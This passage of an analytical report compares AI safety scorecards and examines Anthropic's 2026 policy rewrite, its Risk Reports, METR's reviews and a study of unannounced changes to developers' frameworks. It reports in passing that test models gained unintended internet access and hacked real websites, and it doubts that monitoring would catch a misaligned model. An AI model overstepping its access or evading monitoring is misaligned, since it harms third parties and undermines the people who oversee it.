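| Company | Stelling and colleagues (%) | Future of Life Institute (0 to 4.3) | Wan and colleagues (out of 100) | Wang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 2.66 | 46 | 60 or more |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2.28 | 35 | 83 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20 | 2.01 | 41 | 60 or more |
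| Meta | 21 | 1.32 | 31 | 60 or more |
| xAI | 16 | 0.65 | 14 | Not a signatory |

The scales differ, but the rankings can be compared using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a company's ranks in two scorecards, and *n* is the number of companies, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and exactly opposite rankings have a correlation of −1. The SaferAI and Future of Life Institute rankings differ only because Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Each moves by one rank, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The institute's ranking and the transparency ranking also have a correlation of 0.9, because only Google and OpenAI swap places. The SaferAI and transparency rankings have a correlation of 0.7.

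This agreement looks much better than the ESG average of 0.54, but it covers only five companies. Two random rankings of five would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and 0.7 or more about 12%. Identifying xAI as the worst of the five also takes less precision than sorting 924 large companies. The institute and the transparency index have eight companies in common, and the correlation across those falls to 0.79. Their rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which comes fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

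The scorecards aren't independent either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the two scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two teams working independently.

### Sorting the differences

There are too few companies to repeat the ESG calculation, but individual disagreements can still be traced to scope, measurement or weight.

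Google scores higher than OpenAI on transparency because the transparency scorecard covers more than safety. Google earned 4 of the 12 points for disclosing where its training data came from, and OpenAI earned 1. Those disclosures may matter to authors and publishers, but they reveal little about whether either company keeps its safety commitments. On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards in the model, Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI 7 points each, Google 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. Apart from the tie between Anthropic and OpenAI, this matches the Future of Life Institute's order, so most of the disagreement between the two scorecards disappears when they cover roughly the same subject.

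Which companies are scored also depends on a rating's scope. IBM has the highest transparency score in the index's history, but it isn't among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed.

The swap between Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues attribute it to scope, since they scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other raters also counted safety research and model documentation. But the institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind ahead of Meta (C against C−) even in the domain that covers only frameworks and uses SaferAI's indicators. So at least part of the difference must come from measurement, with people reading the same kind of text differently, or from revisions the companies had made in the meantime.

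A gap of one percentage point also means little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three scores from 25% to 50% would add about one point to a company's total. The SaferAI paper gives OpenAI 35% for governance in its results and 39% in its discussion, a larger difference than the one between Google DeepMind and Meta.

The scores for xAI's thresholds are a clearer example of a difference in measurement. The transparency team gave xAI no credit for disclosing risk thresholds. SaferAI gave it 21% for risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes thresholds, which was the same score as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Timing may explain some of the difference, since xAI replaced its draft framework in August 2025, while the transparency team was still scoring. But the results could also differ because the transparency team asked whether a company had disclosed thresholds, while SaferAI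 graded how well its framework defined them.

Weights matter in SaferAI's ranking because several scores are so close:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

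If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, by 21.6% to 21.0%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%. So the claim that Anthropic has the best framework depends on how much governance matters compared with, say, precise thresholds, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, reweighting the six domains would hardly change the order of the five shared companies. Google DeepMind's letter grade is no higher than OpenAI's in any domain, and Meta's is no higher than Google DeepMind's. One explanation is that companies with good practice in one area tend to have it in the others. Another is the rater effect that Berg and his co-authors found among ESG agencies, in which a reviewer's general opinion of a company influences every grade. The institute could test for this effect with the individual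 reviewers' grades, but outsiders can't because those grades are confidential.

The choice of reviewers is open to a similar objection, because a panel with different views might have graded the same evidence differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns don't make their grades wrong, and people who worry about a danger often know most about it.

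Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add their own safety controls. This might explain part of its F, but not its score of only 18 on the transparency index, which rated a closed Mistral model. That index awards a point for open weights, and the companies that had released theirs outscored the rest on average.

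### What a score observes

A promise of outside testing before release looks simple, but the four scorecards give credit for quite different things.

| Scorecard | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | A commitment in the framework to involve outsiders in testing |
| Future of Life Institute | Evidence that independent experts had meaningful access before release |
| Wan and colleagues | Naming the outside organisations that tested the leading model before release |
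| Wang and colleagues | A public company document that demonstrates outside testing |

The invented developer described earlier had outsiders test its first model for three weeks and its fourth not at all. If the first was its leading model, the developer could get full credit from the transparency team by naming the testers. One blog post about the test might have satisfied the White House indicator. SaferAI would score what the developer promises in its framework, so the untested fourth model wouldn't lower the score. Only the Future of Life Institute sets out to assess whether the testers' access was meaningful, and its reviewers would mostly have to rely on the developer's account.

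Three of the four scorecards rely almost entirely on documents that companies wrote or answers they supplied. This suits the transparency index, which is meant to measure disclosure. For the others, it creates a gap between the score and the conduct that readers care about. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. But it also uses some evidence that companies don't control, such as investigative journalism and independent tests of model behavior.

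Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they took frameworks at face value, so a company with strong practices and a thin document can score below one with weak practices and a detailed document. A threshold gets credit for being well defined even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish evaluation results, even though its framework committed it to sharing those results.

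Smaller developers may find it easiest to score well on paper. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and her co-authors regard as the leading developers. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company without a dangerous model can make ambitious promises it may never have to carry out. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third overall, with 24%. The paper discloses SaferAI's role, and readers can check the scores against the published reasoning, but the people who know a rubric best will naturally write documents that do well on it.

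The paper's most encouraging figure has the same weakness. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51%, nearly three times the median, which suggests that much better frameworks are already feasible. But a company could also reach 51% by copying the best passage on each subject from its competitors, before doing anything the passages describe, so it could earn the same score whether or not it kept its promises.

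Copying would carry some risk in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague promises are also harder to violate, so the law may push companies towards the cautious wording that lowers their scores.

### The case for comparing companies anyway

Defenders of scorecards argue that companies care how they look next to their competitors. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The argument is plausible, since managers of American factories seem to have cut emissions after seeing how their plants compared with similar ones. But those managers were comparing tonnes of emissions, and a developer that receives a C has much less idea of what it would need to change to get a B.

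Detailed scores are more useful for this than totals. From SaferAI's 780 entries, each company can see which criterion it failed, what its competitors wrote and how it could improve. The entries also show gaps that an overall percentage hides. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scores above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified. On transparency, no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

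A shared list can also undermine a claim that disclosure is impossible by showing that another developer has done it. IBM received credit for six items that no other company disclosed, including enough detail for outsiders to recreate its training data. Some companies may still have good reasons to withhold such information.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed having a single official ESG rating because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also found that existing ESG scores, though noisy, contain useful information, particularly about share returns. Having several AI safety scorecards makes it harder for a developer to raise its score on all of them with the same few changes. It also lets readers see which conclusions depend on the method, such as the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, and which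 don't, such as xAI's low position.

### Whether developers changed after being scored

The best evidence that scoring has an effect comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed the answers with them. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which largely explains why the average score rose from 37 to 58. In the 2025 edition, companies corrected or added to their disclosures after seeing their initial scores, and gained almost 10 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

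Some of the new information concerned safety. At the end of 2024, most of the signatories that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing adequate on how they protected model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies described their protections, and they credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two groups contain different companies, so the counts can't be compared directly. A new description also doesn't mean that protection has improved, since a company can describe measures it adopted years ago.

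The average score then fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Much of the drop could be due to changes in the indicators. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100, kept only 9 unchanged and deliberately made several harder. The two years' scores aren't directly comparable, which is also true of the American figures on toxic releases.

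A few reversals don't depend on the scoring, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025, although it ranked third overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to keep cooperating, and a scorecard that relies on cooperation loses information when they stop.

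The evidence is weaker for the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that participation had grown from almost nothing to more than half. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and internal discussions don't show that companies changed their practices. In the latest round, xAI did not return the survey, the first time it had failed to do so. The top four developers also retreated from their pledges to pause despite being graded.

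None of these studies has a comparison group like those in the research on emissions and mine safety. Unscored developers might have disclosed just as much, or cut back their disclosures just as far, because of new laws, competition or lawsuits over training data. So far there is some evidence that scorecards can get companies to publish more, at least for a while, and almost none that they have made any company test or protect its models better.

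## Anthropic's 2026 move from fixed thresholds to written risk reports

Anthropic's earlier policy, which earned it the top score in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, described levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that relies much more on written accounts of risk. The change allows a rare comparison of the two approaches within one company. But Anthropic also changed what it would do if its safeguards weren't ready, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

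### How the earlier policy worked

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the policy defined a capability threshold and listed the safeguards a model would need once it reached that threshold. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Staff tested new models against the threshold. If a model was going to reach it before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

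The thresholds were descriptions, not measurements. For example, a model would reach one of them if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. A few procedural rules did contain numbers, including one that called for tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial, but the rule was precise enough for anyone to see that Anthropic had broken it.

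The promise to pause also had an exception. The first version limited this to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

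### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own future commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | AI progress doubles, with two years' worth in one |
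| Response at that threshold | Write a case explaining how Anthropic has made the risk acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and fall if competitors do less | Start lower, and rise if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if it stopped to build safeguards and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead. So it turned its most demanding commitments into recommendations for the industry. It promises to promote these but does not commit to following them if others don't. It kept some commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do, notably the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons that it already had in place. It also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective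 and cost about the same.

Anthropic introduced two new documents to make up for the promises it dropped. In the Risk Report, published every three to six months, it estimates the risk from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. The reports cover released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk, and contain broadly the information that California law and the EU's code of practice now call for. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" and also "no hard commitments".

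### Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, has given the most detailed account of how the old policy affected work inside the company. He thinks it worked well against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic needed every product to have classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. That took cooperation from departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the work would have stalled without a public commitment backed by the company's leaders.

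The results for security were mixed. Staff put a lot of effort into a few conspicuous measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that routine security suffered as a result.

The main problem was the next level, which Karnofsky understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic couldn't achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Its leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company enormous damage, and Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed it. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though.

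That pressure had more influence because the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can remain in this position for a long time, able to defend a judgement that the risk is low or that it is high.

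This comes from someone who wanted the change and was explaining it to critics, but it includes an admission unflattering to the company. Anthropic had also published something similar on 10 February. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

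### The threshold or the penalty

Karnofsky's two main examples both involved thresholds, but one led to useful work and the other put pressure on the company's judgement. They differed in how burdensome it was to respond, so his account is better evidence against attaching a penalty too heavy for the company to bear than against thresholds themselves.

Simple arithmetic shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing that hasn't happened costs the company *F*, and missing a real one costs it *M*. If it considers only its own costs, it will declare a crossing when

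*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the company declares the threshold crossed once it is 50% sure. If a false alarm means a long pause and is nine times as bad as a miss, the company waits until it is 90% sure, even though the threshold's wording is the same.

Anthropic could have reduced the pressure in other ways. It could have kept its thresholds and attached a milder response, such as an outside review within a month. It could also have let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, since that body wouldn't be harmed by a pause. We can't tell from version 3.0 whether either would have worked, because Anthropic changed the thresholds, the response and the form of reporting at the same time.

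Karnofsky describes one benefit of written accounts that doesn't depend on the penalty. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This effect depends on regular reports and on readers who compare them.

### Criticisms of the new policy

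Under the old policy, outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking its promise to pause. Anthropic could now comply even if it released a model whose risk it rated as unacceptably high, as long as it published its reasons. Williams and Freund think this makes such a release more likely, because a published explanation wouldn't cause the outcry that a broken promise would. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

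They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the company has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which roughly means it could replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisation exists to do broader reviews. Karnofsky adds that a reviewer's unfair claims about confidential material are hard to answer in public, so the company wanted to experiment before binding itself. Williams and Freund respond that a firm promise to work with reviewers would encourage suitable organisations to develop.

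The criticism about lost trust is harder to answer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that people made career decisions on that understanding and that Anthropic benefited from it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy.

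Mowshowitz nonetheless prefers an open retreat to a silent one. Williams and Freund agree, because they think dropping the promise openly was better than either way of keeping it. Anthropic could have kept it and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, because outsiders can learn little about what a company will do from a promise it will abandon under pressure.

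Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would weaken their policies without adding any new reporting. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did retreat from their own pause pledges, which is consistent with that fear but doesn't prove they were following Anthropic.

### Later versions and the roadmap

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling AI progress means doubling the pace at which models improve, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz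 considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at only one route to a weapon.

By April, Anthropic had also declared two roadmap goals complete: launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and writing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. These should be more informative, because launching a project is easy and is weak evidence of security.

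The goal for jailbreak testing was better designed. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only "moderate confidence" in meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic's staff didn't control the outsiders' results used as the standard, but Anthropic made the comparison and announced the result.

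The archive preserves each goal's original wording and deadline, so readers can check whether Anthropic softened a goal before declaring it complete. Goals move there when the company has completed or "meaningfully modified" them, so a goal's disappearance from the roadmap doesn't necessarily mean it was met. The October roadmap also added a task, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

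### What the Risk Reports revealed

The first Risk Report came out with version 3.0 in February, and the second, at 186 pages, followed in August. In the second, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run no bioweapon classifiers on about 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and it revised that report's verdict. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk ratings for known types of chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned models, though neither went above "low".

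Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this gap from a policy that promised classifiers. The disclosure is good evidence that a written report can contain more than reassurance. But the missing information was a simple figure, the share of conversations the classifiers covered. If Anthropic had been required to publish that figure regularly, someone would have had to calculate it and might have found the gap sooner.

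The report also disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have known about. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5 model. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much, but admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to having been wrong. Mowshowitz was still unconvinced by several of Anthropic's arguments, including the claim that monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when it later reviewed its records.

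The report's claims differ in how easily an outsider can test them. Anthropic wrote, for example, that its research was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2", which someone with the data can test because it gives a number and a baseline. METR tested it using figures from the private version of the report and got 1.97, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The public wording was narrowly accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2. The private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

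The other passage comes from the argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic draws on its experience of deliberately training flawed models to conclude that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is somewhat unlikely in covered models". Outsiders don't have that experience, and "somewhat unlikely" could mean 10% or 40%. Mowshowitz singles out this claim as hard for an outsider to evaluate. Even a reviewer with full access could judge only the reasoning, because no one can count undiscovered faults.

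### What outside reviewers found

Although the policy didn't require it, Anthropic let METR review parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) published its view of the February section on automated research, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. That conclusion relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who see only the final rating can easily miss that a correct conclusion has inadequate support.

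The terms of these reviews have varied. METR's October review of the August section on misalignment was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

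For a third, much deeper review, METR saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, from August to October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

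More broadly, METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. One calculation, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, gave 1.9, but other plausible assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. So the measurements can't yet show which side of a "twice as fast" threshold a company is on, even though the threshold sounds like a fixed metric.

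METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't weigh the evidence themselves. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern in a race the company wants to slow down, but a company protecting its lead would say the same. METR could at least tell readers where redactions had affected its conclusions.

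### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. But Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

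This is the closest thing to a test of Karnofsky's argument. The new threshold is similar to the old policy's highest one for AI research, which could have forced Anthropic to pause. Now the main consequences are roadmap goals, such as recording critical development work and testing models more systematically for misalignment. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, and the milder consequences may well have made that easier. But five days before the declaration, METR had called an earlier crossing plausible. Companies can also face lawsuits for omitting a known risk from a prospectus, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slower pace since September. Any of these could explain the timing.

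The August report is evidence that lowering the penalty didn't remove the distortion. Anthropic no longer risked a pause by then, but its public wording was still more reassuring than its private estimate.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause covers releases, not development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Anthropic has now at least begun a pause that no rule required, though the policy doesn't prevent it from resuming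 releases whenever it chooses.

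## How much of a revised safety framework the developer's own account reveals

Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining its February 2026 rewrite, but Zhu found that someone relying on that account could clearly identify only 28 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic gave its reasons for dropping the promise to pause but didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

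In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI researchers compared old and new versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks and found that, without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer has learned something or weakened its commitments. They considered Anthropic's rewrite a better example because the company explained its reasoning. Zhu's later, narrower study measured the share of material changes that a developer's own account doesn't identify. Some developers describe their revisions in prose and others in lists, so the study also compares narrative and itemised accounts of revisions.

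### How the study works

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, which gave 19 revisions to study.

| Form of the developer's account | Revisions | Traced in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Redline (the full text with every deletion and insertion marked) | 5, all by Anthropic | 0 |
| Itemised list of changes | 6 | 5 |
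| Narrative, usually an announcement post | 4 | 3 |
| No account | 4, all by xAI | 4 |

Zhu compared the old and new versions one commitment at a time. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new version, then looked for new commitments with no predecessor.

A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding the wording is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counts, but rewording a sentence without changing its force doesn't. A commitment that becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened.

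Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. These are real examples of the three possible answers:

| Code | What changed | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta used to promise not to release models that reached its "high" risk threshold. It can now release them if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
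| Partially announced | Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. The minimum is now every twelve. | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. | Nothing in a list of 12 changes |

There are two versions of the silent revision rate, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a hint like Microsoft's is enough:

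strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Even the strict rate is somewhat lenient toward developers. Anthropic removed a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances, and in its own account said only that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had identified the type of commitment and the direction of the change.

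### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Zhu found 32 material changes. The company announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and did not announce the other 13.

strict rate = (13 + 11) ÷ 32 = 75%

lenient rate = 13 ÷ 32 = 41%

The changes the developer announced were all favourable to it or neutral. It clearly announced 5 of 8 new commitments and 3 of 7 strengthened ones, but none of the 17 it had weakened or removed.

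One of the 17 was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required that the model "has been" used this way, and compared the acceleration with "historical rates". In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu coded the change as partially announced because a reader would know that some definitions had changed, but not that this one no longer included a number.

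Google DeepMind could argue that deleting "e.g. 2x" didn't change the rule, because Zhu's rules treat examples as illustrations. But it also removed the fixed baseline and the word "can", which had covered models capable of the acceleration even if nobody had used them for it. METR could test Anthropic's claim about its own research speed because Anthropic had given a number. An outsider with the same access to Google DeepMind would now have to decide which historical rates to use and how much acceleration counts as substantial.

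The company also dropped a figure from the cyberattack threshold, a cut in the attacker's costs of "an order of magnitude or more". It had promised to update its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptably low, through further testing, but now said it might do so "if deemed necessary". The "Past Updates and Changes" section of version 3.0 contains only links to the two earlier versions. The research threshold still had no number in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

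### Most changes are hard to find

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with a developer's account. Developers announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% on a strict reading, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% on a lenient reading, which does not. The strict rate for individual revisions ranged from 48% to 86%.

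These percentages depend on how finely the text is divided. If a developer changes three commitments in a paragraph and mentions only one of the changes, the other two count as silent. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for whole sections of each framework, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

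The main figures also leave out the worst case, xAI, whose rate is undefined because it published no account of the 88 material changes it made over four revisions. If those changes counted as silent, the strict rate for all twelve revisions would be 71%.

Developers can also change a framework without changing its version label. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way, most with trivial differences such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file, also labelled 1.1, that no longer covered models that only match the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

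### Prose, lists and redlines

Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70%, compared with 61% for itemised ones. With only three narrative revisions and five itemised ones, that gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions "narrative", about 13% produce a gap at least as large.

The length of the account made little difference. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest rate in the study, 48%, while Anthropic wrote 14,000 words and had a rate of 67%. The strict rate had a rank correlation of only −0.24 with the number of words but −0.58 with the number of separate items in the account, so developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified.

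Zhu takes this as a sign that listing changes helps, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of that size isn't unusual by chance with eight cases, and it shrinks to −0.13 if one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items for revisions of similar size, yet Microsoft's strict rate was 86%. A list of six vague headings is no more useful than a vague paragraph. To be useful, each entry has to identify a particular commitment and how it changed.

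A redline necessarily shows every change. Zhu examined what it adds by tracing Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while the changelog and version history without it identified only three on the strict reading.

But a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment. Even in this small revision, 6 of the 15 marked passages were editorial, such as a new date. Redlines are least helpful for complete rewrites, where nearly everything is marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the 2026 rewrite, which was the largest.

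Anyone with both versions can produce a redline in seconds, so keeping old versions public may matter more than marking them up. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for legal purposes, with an itemised changelog covering four versions. It has removed the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

### Are developers hiding weaker commitments?

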